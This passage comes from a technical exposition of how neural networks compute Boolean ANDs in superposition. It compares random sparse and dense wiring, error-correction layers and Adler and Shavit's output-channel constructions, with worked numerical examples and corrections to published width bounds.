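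Dense wiring with this bias is more sensitive to the number of active features. At density 1/2, a bias set for 100 active features assumes a typical total of 50. If only 80 are active, the typical total is 40, few neurons have totals near the bend, and the reading of a true AND drops to less than a tenth of its proper value. Weights balanced between positive and negative avoid this shift because the average total stays at 0 however many features are active.

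### Random Gaussian weights

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of this kind also works with dense weights. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and set every bias to 0. Practically no weight is zero, so each neuron takes input from all m features. For fixed s, a width of order 1/ε², up to powers of log m, is enough to make the AND of every pair of features readable with error ε.

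The readout for x and y again has entries of both signs. A neuron's entry is +η if its weights for x and y have the same sign and −η if they have opposite signs, where η is a scaling factor. If y is off, its weight does not affect the neuron's output but still determines the sign of the entry. Both signs are equally likely, so the contributions cancel on average. The same holds if x is off.

If both features are on, the neuron adds both weights to its total. Weights with the same sign push the total well above or below where the other features put it, while weights with opposite signs partly cancel and move it less. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, so a wider spread of totals means a higher average output. Neurons whose two weights have the same sign therefore have a higher average output than the others, and the readout turns this difference into a 1.

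How the error depends on s follows from comparing this difference with the noise. The other active features add a random total of size about √s to each neuron. The weights for x and y make a difference beyond a plain sum only if that total happens to lie within about 1 of the bend in the ReLU, which has a probability of order 1/√s. For weights of variance 1 and large s, the average signal per neuron is about 0.25/√s. The neuron's output varies by about 0.58·√s. Adding up d neurons improves the ratio of signal to noise by √d, which leaves an error of about

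(0.58·√s)/(0.25/√s)/√d ≈ 2.3·s/√d.

With four active features and 10,000 neurons, the scatter is about 0.08. A bound that holds for every pair and every allowed input is larger by a logarithmic factor.

The detailed theorem in the appendix to Hänni and colleagues' paper has a different dependence on s. When the input has no interference of its own, the theorem gives an error of order √(s/d). The proof correctly derives a signal of order 1/√s and noise of order √s per neuron, but its last lines do not divide the noise by the signal. Doing so gives s/√d. The factor η of order √s/d in their main text leads to the same result, and Newgas's separate estimate for dense two-valued weights agrees, with a variance of order s²/d. For fixed s, the slip does not affect how the width depends on m or ε, but for 100 active features the printed rate understates the required width by a factor of about 100.

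The short statement of the theorem also allows any number of active features up to s, but this readout is scaled correctly for only one number. The signal falls as one over the square root of the number of active features, so a readout scaled for 16 gives about 2 instead of 1 for a true AND when only four are active. The appendix version avoids this by assuming that all input vectors have nearly the same length. For inputs of varying length, Hänni and colleagues put a small network in front that estimates the length and adds a random vector to bring the length to a fixed value. This increases the depth from one layer to three.

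Hänni and colleagues remark that a readout entry can use the product of the two weights instead of their signs, because the entry only needs to change sign when either weight does. The product gives the most influence to neurons with large weights for both features, which carry more of the signal. For large s, this reduces the error to about 1.5·s/√d, the same as for 0/1 weights with a well-chosen bias.

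The Gaussian layer has the same distribution of weights as a network before any training. Hänni and colleagues present the result as evidence that training could start from a state in which every AND is already readable. The result also makes probes harder to interpret. Probes are readouts that researchers fit to a network's activations to test whether it has computed some property. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe can find an AND in random activations, so a successful probe is no evidence that later layers use the result. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's 2024 observation that probes on language models can find the exclusive or of arbitrary pairs of features.

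### What sparse wiring contributes

Newgas describes sparse weights as the usual way these constructions keep irrelevant inputs out of a neuron. The averaging readout needs this sparsity because all its weights are positive, so the interference can only add up. With negative weights, the interference largely cancels, and sparse connections are not required to compute all the ANDs or to achieve the 1/√d rate.

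Sparse wiring makes the construction much simpler. The averaging readout for a pair uses only the neurons that read both features, 25 of the 10,000 in the example, while the signed readouts use the whole layer. Its proof requires only counting the neurons that read two or three given features, whereas the Gaussian proof requires comparing averages whose difference is much smaller than the noise.

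A sparse layer also needs fewer weights. At a density of 0.05, the layer with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons has about 500,000 connections instead of 10 million. With four active features, the signed readout at that density has a scatter of 0.09, compared with about 0.08 for the Gaussian layer with the sign readout. Removing 95% of the connections barely changes the noise here because 0.05 is not far below 1/s.

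These comparisons all assume basis-aligned input, where an inactive feature is exactly 0, so a neuron can connect to any number of inactive features without extra noise. When the input is already in superposition, an inactive feature no longer reads as exactly 0, and every connection adds some interference.

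## Stacking layers when the inputs are already in superposition

The first layer outputs its ANDs as overlapping patterns across its neurons, so the second layer's input is not basis-aligned. A neuron in the second layer can't connect to a feature directly, because it connects to the d coordinates of its input vector and every feature is spread over many of them.

### Sparse over features, dense over coordinates

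As in the first section, the features have nearly orthogonal directions of length 1, and the input vector is the sum of the active features' directions. The dot product of the input vector with a feature's direction gives that feature's value plus interference of about √(s/d).

Hänni and colleagues reuse their sparse layer by feeding it these readings. Let W be the d × m matrix of 0s and 1s from the basis-aligned construction, and let R be the m × d matrix whose rows are the readouts. For an input vector a, the layer computes ReLU(WRa − 1). Computing the readings takes no extra layer, because WR is a single d × d matrix.

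WR is dense even though W is sparse. Each row of WR is the sum of the directions of all the features that one neuron reads. With 50,000 features, 10,000 neurons and a density of 0.05, that is a sum of 2,500 random directions. Each of the neuron's 10,000 weights is then a random number of typical size 0.5, and practically none is zero. The density p still describes which features a neuron reads, but counting zeros in WR would not reveal it.

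Conversely, a neuron with a sparse row of weights, connected to only 100 of the 10,000 coordinates, can still depend on all 50,000 features. If the feature directions are dense, every feature has some value on those 100 coordinates, so each one affects the neuron with a small random weight.

WR also can't reproduce the intended wiring exactly. The weight a neuron actually gives a feature is the dot product of the neuron's row with the feature's direction. This is about 1 for a feature the neuron is meant to read. For any other feature, it is the sum of 2,500 overlaps of about ±0.01 each, or about ±0.5, so in this example a removed connection comes back as a random weight about half as strong as a real one.

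### The noise from reading many features

These unwanted weights add noise to each neuron's total. A neuron adds up about mp readings, each off by about √(s/d). Independent errors add up as the square root of their number, so the noise in the total is about

√(mp) · √(s/d) = √(mps/d).

Li and colleagues prove that if the directions are random Gaussian vectors, the readings of the inactive features are independent normal variables given the input vector, each with a variance of about s/d.

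Unlike the interference with basis-aligned input, this noise grows with m even if s stays the same.

This noise raises the readout when x is on and y is off. Each shared reader then sits at its firing threshold, where the ReLU lets positive noise through and blocks negative noise. The average output therefore rises by about 0.4 times the noise, however many neurons the readout averages over. The table shows the effect for 10,000 neurons, a density of 0.05 and four active features. With basis-aligned input, the last two columns would be 0.15 and 1.10 at every size.

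| Features m | Features per neuron | Noise in a neuron's total | Expected readout, only x on | Expected readout, both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 1.29 |

At 50,000 features the readout is no longer useful by the standard of the first section. It should be 0 both on an empty input and when only x and three other features are on, but it is 0.50 in the second case. Even with the best constant term, the error is 0.25 in each case.

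Lower density now reduces the number of readings as well as the overlap with active features. At a density of 0.02, the expected false readout for 50,000 features falls from 0.50 to 0.30. But at that density a pair of features shares only four readers on average, and about 23 million of the 1.25 billion pairs share none.

The density p cannot fall below about 1/√d, because a pair has p²d shared readers on average and needs at least about one. At that density, the noise formula gives √(ms/d^(3/2)), which stays below a fixed limit only if d^(3/2) grows at least as fast as ms. For a fixed s, the width d must therefore be at least of order m^(2/3).

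The constants matter a good deal. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, but with 10,000 neurons, p = 1/√d and four active features, the noise would be 2. If each pair instead has 25 shared readers and the noise is 0.45, the layer needs about 215,000 neurons, and its typical error is about 0.1 with a constant term in the readout. The number of neurons is still about a fifth of the number of features and far smaller than the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs.

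Choosing the feature directions more cleverly would barely help. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that for m features in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap between features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). This holds for any directions and any linear readouts scaled to give 1 for their own feature. For 50,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is therefore at least 0.0089. Using random directions and reading each feature by a dot product with its own direction gives 0.01, and random directions with the best linear readout practically reach the bound.

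Directions in trained networks are slightly worse. The same paper examined 24 published matrices from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break a model's activations down into features) and 16 published weight matrices from a language model. Their mean squared overlap, under the best readout, exceeded the bound by between 0.5% and 20%. This would raise the noise in a neuron's total by at most about 10%, so random directions are a reasonable model on average. Individual features can be much harder to recover. In all 40 matrices, some feature became unrecoverable by any linear rule at a smaller number of active features than in a random matrix of the same shape.

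Cleaning the readings before adding them together would remove the noise entirely, but it would take at least one neuron per feature, and the layer is meant to have fewer neurons than features.

### Two published widths

Hänni and colleagues give two different widths for U-AND on superposed input. The abstract gives m^(2/3) and the theorem in the body gives √m/ε², both up to powers of log m. For a million features, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, leaving out the log factors and the 1/ε².

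The sparse construction supports only the first. With √m neurons and the lowest usable density, the noise is √s · m^(1/8), which grows with m. For a million features, 1,000 neurons and four active features, each neuron takes input from about 32,000 features, and its noise is about 11 against a signal of 1. The proof sketch includes the statement that careful tracking of the errors leads to √m, but not the tracking itself.

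The appendix derives √m in another way, which does not work either. It starts from a theorem about a chosen list of gates, with about as many gates as features. The printed condition on the input error multiplies by d, but based on the counts in the proof it should divide by d. No superposed input could satisfy the condition as printed. With the corrected condition, m gates need a width of about m^(2/3). The appendix then sets all but √m of the features to 0 and uses one gate for each pair of the remaining features, or about m/2 gates. If M = √m is the number of features still in use, the width m^(2/3) equals M^(4/3). This is more neurons than features, whereas the width stated in the corollary is √M.

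A related theorem in the paper, on small circuits, combines a width of √m with an error of m^(−1/3). The bound from *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* rules this combination out for large m. One counterexample is a circuit that passes its m inputs through unchanged. Its readouts on the m inputs with a single active feature form an m × m table with values near 1 on the diagonal. Since d neurons and a constant term produce the whole table, its rank is at most d + 1, and some entry off the diagonal must be at least about 1/√d. At a width of √m, that is m^(−1/4), which is larger than m^(−1/3). An error of m^(−1/3) equals 1/√d at a width of m^(2/3), so the theorem's error fits the width in the abstract rather than the width in the theorem.

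### A dense random matrix on the same input

Dense weights do work at a width of √m, and at much smaller widths. Hänni and colleagues apply the Gaussian layer from the previous section directly to the superposed input, using a d × d weight matrix without a readout matrix before it. For fixed s, the AND of every pair of features can then be read with an error of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of features can be any fixed power of d.

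Inactive features add no noise in this layer because it does not have to reproduce a planned set of connections. The weight a neuron gives to feature x is the dot product of the neuron's row with the direction of x. The readout for a pair uses these actual weights, so none of them counts as an error. A neuron's total is the sum of these weights over the active features, so the active features outside the pair contribute about √s in total, whatever m is.

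The idea is easiest to follow with squaring in place of the ReLU, which is where Hänni and colleagues say they took it from. Let w be a neuron's row of random weights and φ_x and φ_y the directions of the two features. Give the neuron a readout entry of (w · φ_x)(w · φ_y). The average of this entry times the neuron's output (w · a)² is

2(φ_x · a)(φ_y · a) + (φ_x · φ_y)|a|².

The first term is twice the product of the two readings, which is close to 2 if both features are on and close to 0 otherwise. The second is an offset that depends on the input only through its length, so subtracting a constant removes it if all inputs have the same length. This is one reason the theorem assumes inputs of nearly equal length. For small overlaps, a ReLU layer behaves in much the same way.

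Interference in the readings causes little harm because the readout follows their product. With 10,000 neurons and four active features, the reading of an inactive feature is off by about 0.02, which adds about 0.02 to the AND's scatter of about 0.08. These figures are the same for 50,000 features and for a million. By contrast, a sparse layer with a density of 0.05 would have noise of about 4.5 per neuron at a million features.

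Even with that sparse layer, a different readout should in principle still be able to read the ANDs. Each row of WR would be the sum of 50,000 random directions, so it would be close to Gaussian. A readout that used the neuron's actual weights, instead of the intended 0s and 1s, would treat the layer as a dense random one. The m^(2/3) limit therefore comes from combining sparse wiring with an averaging readout, a design in which removing connections adds noise.

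Stacking dense layers causes a problem because each layer computes every AND, including those that aren't needed. Four active features produce 6 true ANDs, and if each further layer takes every pair, the number rises to 15, then 105, then 5,460. The interference √(s/d) in 10,000 dimensions would then be about 0.7. To run a particular circuit, a network has to pass on only the gates that the circuit uses, by reading them out and writing them into new directions. This brings back the noise from adding up many readings and the growth of errors from layer to layer.

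### The error-correction layer

Hänni and colleagues deal with both problems by inserting error-correction layers. Each layer takes m features in superposition, which can each be read with some error, and returns the same features with a smaller error.

The layer gives each feature a new random code across the d neurons. Each entry of the code is nonzero with probability p = 1/√(ds), and nonzero entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature uses about pd = √(d/s) neurons. With d = 10,000 and s = 4, p is 0.005 and each feature uses about 50 neurons. If there are 10,000 features, each neuron is also in the codes of about 50 features.

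The layer first reads every feature from the old directions, and each neuron adds up the readings of its features, each multiplied by its sign from the code. Without reading errors, this sum would be an integer, because active features contribute 1 or −1 and inactive ones contribute 0. Four active features occupy at most about 200 of the 10,000 neurons, so most of these integers are 0. Reading errors shift each sum slightly away from its integer.

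A staircase function then rounds the sum to an integer. It is flat within 1/3 of each integer from −2 to 2, rises in the middle third between them, and stays at ±2 for larger sums. Each staircase takes eight ReLUs, so the layer contains 80,000 ReLUs for its 10,000 outputs. Any sum that is off by less than 1/3 comes out as an exact integer, which removes the earlier reading errors. When m is much larger than d, applying staircases to sums of readings takes far fewer ReLUs than applying one to each feature.

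Interference is one of two things that can go wrong at a neuron. It is the total of the reading errors from all the features the neuron serves, most of which are inactive. If it exceeds 1/3, the staircase no longer returns the right integer. The random signs make the errors partly cancel, so if each reading is off by ε, the interference is about ε√(mp). With mp = 50 features per neuron and a reading error of 0.02, it is about 0.14.

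When two active features share a neuron (a collision), the staircase's rounding preserves their sum, even if it is 2 or −2. The sum can exceed the staircase's range only if at least three active features have the same sign at one neuron. With four active features, this happens somewhere in the layer about once in 800 inputs.

Collisions nevertheless determine the output error. The readout for a feature is the signed average over its 50 neurons. An inactive feature shares about one neuron with the four active ones, and that neuron contributes ±1/50, or 0.02, to the readout. The expected number of shared neurons is s · p²d = 1 for any s. Each feature has about √(d/s) neurons, so one shared neuron gives an error of about √(s/d). Hänni and colleagues prove this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

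The density of the code is a compromise, as it is in the AND layer. A denser code assigns more features to each neuron, which increases the interference, while the typical output error stays at √(s/d). A code sparser than 1/√(ds) would give each feature so few neurons that a single chance overlap would cause an error larger than √(s/d). Hänni and colleagues' choice is therefore about the sparsest code that keeps the output error at that level, and at this density removing connections reduces the noise.

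### How many features the correction can handle

Keeping the interference below 1/3 requires a reading error below

ε = (1/3) · (sd)^(1/4)/√m.

The printed theorem gives a bound of d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2) · s^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors. This is stricter by a factor of √s than the count in its proof requires. For 10,000 neurons and four active features, the formula gives the values below.

| Features m | Features per neuron | Interference from reading errors of 0.02 | Reading error that makes it 1/3 |
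|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 55,000 | 275 | 0.33 | 0.020 |

At about 55,000 features, the largest input error the layer can tolerate equals the error of its own output, so the layer no longer reduces the error. In general this limit is d^(3/2)/(9√s), which is why the method handles only about d^(3/2) features. Each neuron of the correction layer adds up m/√(sd) linear readings, and the typical error of such a reading can't be much below 1/√d.

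The figure of 55,000 ignores logarithms, which matter at this size. It is based on comparing the typical interference with the limit of 1/3, but the interference varies from neuron to neuron. If its typical size is 1/3, about a third of the neurons lie beyond the flat part of the staircase. The resulting errors add about 0.046 to the error of each readout, which is more than the original 0.02.

Treating the interference as normally distributed gives a better estimate of what happens when the layer is repeated. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 features, about 2% of the neurons lie beyond the flat part, and the readout error settles at about 0.02. With 20,000 features, the error grows from 0.020 to 0.025 after one layer and 0.037 after two, and the correction fails soon afterwards. A layer of this width can therefore hold the error steady for only about as many features as it has neurons,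 so there is hardly any superposition. The advantage of d^(3/2) appears in wider layers. By the same calculation, a million neurons can sustain several million features.

### Deep circuits

The main result on depth comes from alternating AND layers with error-correction layers. Hänni and colleagues state that a network of width about m^(2/3)s², up to powers of log m, and depth 2L can emulate a Boolean circuit with L layers of at most m gates each, where L is at most a power of m. A single layer can also compute a circuit of several layers (see the section on random subsets), but the width it needs grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. With the alternating construction, only the number of layers grows, in proportion to L.

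Without correction, errors can grow exponentially. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports that errors became too large over several layers in an early design for placing many small networks inside a large one.

The circuit must be sparse, with at most s gates outputting 1 in each layer. This excludes many ordinary circuits. A NOR gate, for example, outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 0, so it would be on for almost every input, and a layer with many such gates would have more than s of them on when s is small. The result therefore suits circuits of ANDs, ORs and similar gates that output 0 when all their inputs are 0.

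The theorem also excludes a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit is sparse. On any given input, the random weights fail with probability smaller than one over any fixed power of m. If s is fixed, there are at most about m^s inputs, so some choice of weights works for all of them, as it did for the basis-aligned layer. The exclusion matters if s grows with m, because there may then be too many inputs for this argument.

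The argument for the whole network is only a short sketch, although a July 2024 note added to *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* describes the paper as ending in a formal proof of this result. The appendix has proofs for the correction layer and for an AND layer with a chosen list of gates, but the AND layers in the sketch for deep circuits rely on the theorem with the unsupported width of √m.

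The proof for the AND layer also has a gap. It assumes that small noise at a neuron barely affects the output, as in the correction layer, but the AND layer uses a plain ReLU, which is not flat around its firing threshold. When exactly one input of a gate is on, the ReLU passes positive noise but blocks negative noise, so the gate's readout is too high by about 0.4 times the noise. The stated output error, s/√d, omits this error. Replacing each ReLU with a ramp that stays at 0 up to a sum of 4/3 and reaches 1 at 5/3 would close the gap, but would require two ReLUs per neuron.

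Even an AND error of s/√d reduces the capacity at a width of 10,000. With s = 4, this error is 0.04, twice the error that the correction layer leaves. The interference in the next correction layer then reaches 1/3 at about 14,000 features instead of 55,000.

It is uncertain whether trained networks contain anything like these correction layers. In experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) on GPT-2 small, an early language model, small changes to the activations barely affected the output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* cites newer work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who perturbed the activations of large language models and reported evidence of correction specific to individual features.

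The limit of d^(3/2) features comes from this design, in which the next layer works with approximate readings and the correction layer tolerates only a small error in them. Adler and Shavit instead apply a threshold between layers that turns every output into an exact 0 or 1, so no noise carries over to the next layer.

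## Exact answers from random output channels

The layers described so far give each feature a random set of neurons, so chance determines which neurons two features share. Adler and Shavit's network computes a chosen list of m′ ANDs rather than the AND of every pair, and it gives the random sets to the AND gates instead of the features. Each gate has its own small random set of neurons, called its output channel, and both of the gate's inputs connect to every neuron in that channel.

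### Five gates on eight neurons

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) illustrate the idea with three gates and channels of two neurons. They also looked for such channels in trained networks. The layer below is slightly larger than their example, with six features (A to F), five gates and eight neurons. Its input is basis-aligned, so every feature arrives as an exact 0 or 1.

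| Gate | Channel |
|---|---|
| A and B | neurons 1 and 4 |
| C and D | neurons 2 and 6 |
| E and F | neurons 3 and 7 |
| A and C | neurons 5 and 8 |
| B and E | neurons 4 and 7 |

A feature connects with weight 1 to the channels of all the gates it feeds, so A connects to neurons 1, 4, 5 and 8. Every neuron has a bias of −1, and each gate's readout is the average of its two neurons.

If C and D are on, neurons 2 and 6 each output 1. C also reaches neurons 5 and 8, but alone it only brings them to their firing threshold, so they output 0. The gate for C and D reads 1 and the other four read 0, which is correct.

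If A and B are on, neurons 1 and 4 output 1, and the gate for A and B reads 1. But neuron 4 also belongs to the channel for B and E, so the gate for B and E reads 1/2 although E is off. A and E have no gate of their own, but both connect to neuron 4. When those two are on, the gates for A and B and for B and E both read 1/2 instead of 0.

When two features are on, every true gate in this layer reads 1 and no false gate reads more than 1/2, so a threshold at 3/4 always gives the right answer. Longer channels can tolerate more shared neurons, since each one adds only 1/25 to the reading in a channel of 25. The layer has more neurons than gates, so it shows the mechanism without any superposition.

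### The full layer, step by step

In the full construction, the input is in superposition too. Each feature has a code, which is a random set of about c neurons, where c is of order log m′. The output channels have about the same size. An active feature sets all the neurons in its code to 1. The basic version allows at most two active features.

1. Decode the input. The reading of a feature is the average activation of the neurons in its code. An active feature reads 1. An inactive one reads 0, or a little more if its code overlaps with an active one.
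2. Route the readings to the channels. Each neuron adds up the readings of all the features that feed a gate whose channel includes it, and subtracts 1.
3. Apply the ReLU and a threshold. Values below 1/4 become 0 and values above 3/4 become 1.
4. Read out each gate by averaging over its channel.
5. Re-encode the results. Each gate gets a fresh random code for the next layer, and each neuron adds up the readouts of the gates whose codes include it. A second threshold turns these sums into 0s and 1s.

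The readings require no separate neurons, as in the random-subset layer on superposed input, because decoding and routing combine into a single d × d matrix, and reading out and re-encoding combine into another. Adler and Shavit build the threshold from two successive ReLUs, first y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y), so one layer of gates takes four layers of ReLUs.

The first threshold removes any noise below 1/4, including the positive noise that a plain ReLU lets through when exactly one of a gate's inputs is on.

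After the second threshold, the activations are exactly the codes of the true gates. A linear readout of a single gate is still imperfect because codes overlap, but this interference doesn't grow with depth. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* makes the same distinction more generally. A linear readout can't return the exact values of more features than there are dimensions, but thresholding that readout can identify exactly which features are active.

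A random draw of codes and channels can fail, so Adler and Shavit test the finished layer on every pair of active inputs and draw again if any answer is wrong. A layer that passes makes no errors on the inputs it is meant for. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs to test.

### Why the width is about √m′ · log m′

The width follows from the noise in step 2. Suppose each feature feeds one gate. Two active features occupy about 2c of the d neurons, so the reading of an inactive feature is 2c/d on average. Each neuron belongs to about m′c/d channels and reads two features for each of them. The average noise in a neuron's total is therefore

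(2m′c/d) · (2c/d) = 4m′c²/d².

Keeping this below 1/4 requires d to be at least 4c√m′. The noise must also stay close to its average at every neuron and for every pair of active features, so c must grow as log m′. Together these conditions give Adler and Shavit's width, of order √m′ · log m′. The readout in step 4 also adds noise, because the channel of a true gate overlaps with other channels, but by the same count this is only about m′c²/d².

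The constants are large. In a layer of 10,000 neurons with channels of 25 neurons, the average noise reaches 1/4 at 10,000 gates, or one gate per neuron. A guarantee for every pair of inputs requires more neurons. If we treat the chance overlaps as a Poisson count, a million gates with separate inputs would need channels of roughly 90 neurons and a layer of about 1.5 million neurons, compared with one million for the simple design with one neuron per gate. The construction starts to save neurons at around 2.5 million gates, and at 100 million gates it needs about 19 million neurons.

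### Features that feed many gates

A feature that feeds t gates connects to t channels of c neurons each, or about tc neurons. With d neurons in total, two such features overlap by chance in about (tc)²/d neurons, whether or not they share a gate. With 10,000 neurons and channels of 25, the chance overlap is about 0.06 neurons if each feature feeds one gate, but 25 neurons if each feeds 20 gates, which is as many as a true gate would activate.

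Beyond that, output channels become unreliable. A feature that feeds 1,000 gates would connect to about 92% of the neurons in this layer. When that feature and an unrelated feature x are both active, about 92% of the neurons in the channel of any gate that x feeds receive two active inputs. The gate then reads about 0.92 even if its actual second input is off.

Adler and Shavit call a feature heavy if it feeds more than m′^(1/4) gates, and light otherwise. A heavy feature connects to a random set of neurons with density m′^(−1/4), regardless of how many gates it feeds. This is the random-subset method from the earlier sections, which Adler and Shavit call input channels. Two heavy features share about d/√m′ neurons, which is again of order log m′.

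The two methods use the same number of connections at the dividing line, m′^(1/4). With random subsets, each feature must connect to √(cd) neurons for every pair to share c of them. With output channels, each feature connects to tc neurons, which is the same number when t = √(d/c). Since d/c is of order √m′, this value of t is of order m′^(1/4). In the layer of 10,000 neurons with 25 per gate, it is 20.

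Giving every feature a random subset would also fail, because the readings would be too noisy. A list of m′ gates can involve up to 2m′ features. If all these features connected with density m′^(−1/4), each neuron would read about 2m′^(3/4) of them, compared with only about 2√m′ when using output channels. Heavy features don't cause this problem because there are few of them. The gates have 2m′ inputs in total and each heavy feature accounts for more than m′^(1/4) of these, so there are fewer than 2m′^(3/4) heavy features and each neuron reads at most about 2√m′ of them.

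The construction therefore sorts the gates by their inputs (two light features, two heavy ones, or one of each) and gives each group its own neurons. In the mixed gates, which are the hardest, the heavy feature gets a random set of neurons and its light partner connects to a random fraction m′^(−1/4) of that set, which again leaves about log m′ neurons for the gate.

This fails for features that feed more than √m′ gates, because too many of their partners would share the same neurons. Adler and Shavit instead connect each such feature to a constant fraction of the neurons in a separate group. If two of these features are active, a constant fraction of the group fires and swamps every readout. An extra neuron detects this case and switches off all the group's gates through a large negative weight. This gives the correct output because each of those gates also needs a light feature, and at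 most two features are active at once, so no light feature can be on.

No such repair exists for ORs. A feature that feeds many ORs turns them all on by itself, so the output is no longer sparse. Adler and Shavit show that superposition cannot compute a list of ORs if one feature feeds too many of them.

### How dense the connections are

The density of connections depends on how many gates a feature feeds. The middle column leaves out constant factors.

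| Feature | Density p | With 10,000 neurons and 25 per gate |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds one gate | 1/√m′ | 0.0025 |
| Feeds t gates, up to m′^(1/4) | t/√m′ | about 0.0025t |
| Heavy | m′^(−1/4) | 0.05 |

In terms of the width d, a density of 1/√m′ is about log m′/d. Random subsets chosen without regard to the gates need a density of at least about 1/√d, because every pair of features must share neurons. Output channels guarantee shared neurons only for the pairs on the list. If each feature feeds one gate, about 94% of the other pairs in the layer of 10,000 neurons share no neuron. No readout can supply the ANDs of those pairs, but they aren't on the list. A designer who knows the gates can therefore remove 95% of the connections of a random-subset layer and still have 25 neurons for every gate.

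Lower density helps most when the removed connections are used to add more neurons. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) makes this argument for channel codes in general. It holds the number of nonzero weights fixed while adding neurons, and predicts fewer overlaps between codes without any loss of coverage. This is consistent with the noise formula above, where doubling d with the same c keeps the number of connections from features to channels the same and divides the average noise by four.

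These densities describe which features a neuron reads, but the actual weights connect neurons to neurons. Those weights are sparse too, unlike the weights of the random-subset layer on superposed input. The weight from one neuron to another is nonzero only if the second neuron reads some feature whose code includes the first. The expected number of such features is 2m′c²/d², half the average noise, so if the average noise is below 1/4, at most about one weight in eight is nonzero. The weights can also be coarse, because the thresholds remove small errors. Adler and Shavit use whole-number multiples of a single constant.

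### More than two active features

Two active features make at most one listed AND true, so the next layer receives at most one active feature and all its ANDs are 0. Chaining layers of ANDs is therefore of little use in the basic version, unless some outputs pass on single features.

Most of the construction works for any fixed number of active features, except the neuron that switches off the mixed gates. If two very heavy features and a light one are active, that neuron would switch off gates that should be on. Adler and Shavit avoid this by running many copies of the network. They arrange the copies in groups of two and assign each feature at random to one copy in each group. If s features are active, the probability that a given pair of them lands in the same copy of a group without the other s − 2 is 1/2^(s−1). A detector silences any copy that receives more than two active features,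 and the network adds the outputs of the remaining copies and caps the sum at 1.

There must be enough copies that, for every set of s features, each pair in the set appears in some copy without the set's other features. This multiplies the width by a factor of order s · 2^s · log m. For 1,000 features with four active, 394 copies are enough, each with about a quarter of the gates. The network can remain in superposition only while s is at most of order log m′. By contrast, the width grows only as s² in the random-subset layer for basis-aligned input.

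The extra active features also make larger ANDs possible. Adler and Shavit compute the AND of k features as a binary tree of two-input ANDs, which multiplies the depth by about log k. Hänni and colleagues compute such ANDs in a single layer, which avoids the extra depth but needs denser connections.

### Why the published widths do not form a ranking

Hänni and colleagues and Adler and Shavit published the following widths. The second and third rows leave out powers of log m.

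| Result | Gates | Input | Active features | Width | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | every pair of m features | basis-aligned | at most s, fixed | log⁸m/ε² | within ε |
| Hänni and colleagues | every pair of m features | in superposition | at most s, fixed | √m/ε² | within ε |
| Hänni and colleagues | up to m chosen gates per layer | in superposition | at most s in each layer | m^(2/3)s² | approximate, for all but a negligible fraction of inputs |
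| Adler and Shavit | m′ chosen gates | in superposition | at most 2 | √m′ · log m′ | exact after a threshold |

Computing every pair requires smaller widths than computing a given list of pairs, even though it looks harder. If the list contains all pairs, m′ is about m²/2 and √m′ is about 0.7m, so the width of Adler and Shavit's layer would exceed the number of features. U-AND doesn't need this width because it is one fixed task, so its weights don't have to specify a list of gates.

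U-AND also stops once its results can be read out. Its width doesn't include the neurons needed to select some of those results and write them into a compact code for the next layer, while Adler and Shavit's width does. For this reason, they describe the original random-subset layer, which has neither its inputs nor its outputs in superposition, as only partly in superposition.

Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold also turns the approximate readouts into exact bits, so the difference between approximate and exact answers explains less than it seems to. But a separate threshold for each of the 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features would take at least one neuron per AND. Adler and Shavit instead re-encode first, then apply their thresholds to the d neurons of the code.

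The third and fourth rows are the closest match, since both concern chosen gates with superposed inputs and outputs. Here the kind of readout does affect the width, because it affects the length of the codes. Hänni and colleagues' correction layer uses codes of about √(d/s) neurons, while Adler and Shavit's codes have only about log m′. In these shorter codes, a chance overlap changes a readout by about 1/log m′, which is too much for an accurate linear value but harmless if the total stays below a threshold. Each neuron is also shared by fewer features, which raises the number of gates a layer can handle from about d^(3/2) to about d², up to logarithmic factors.

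These two widths also depend on s, the number of active features in the inputs covered. At s = 2 and for very large lists, √m′ · log m′ is smaller than m^(2/3). But Hänni and colleagues' width grows as s², and Adler and Shavit's general width grows as s · 2^s. With 20 active features, these factors are 400 and about 20 million.

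## Placing whole small networks on random subsets of neurons

Adler and Shavit give each AND gate its own small channel of neurons, and the same approach extends to whole networks. Suppose T small networks, called circuits, do unrelated jobs, and we want to pack them into one large network with fewer neurons than they have in total. The large network only has to work when at most k circuits are active, just as the layers described earlier only had to work for s active features. Circuits are harder to pack than single gates because they have several layers, and errors in each layer carry over to the next.

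Each circuit has q neurons per layer, and the large network has d, as before. The circuits are in superposition if Tq is greater than d.

### The first sketch and the error it left out

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) sketched the first general method. Both the small networks, called circuits, and the large network have a residual stream, a vector carried through the network to which each layer adds its output. Each circuit gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream and a random set of neurons in every layer. About log d neurons in the large network act as copies of each circuit neuron, and the readout averages the copies. The subspaces are nearly orthogonal, so an active circuit interferes only slightly with what another circuit reads.

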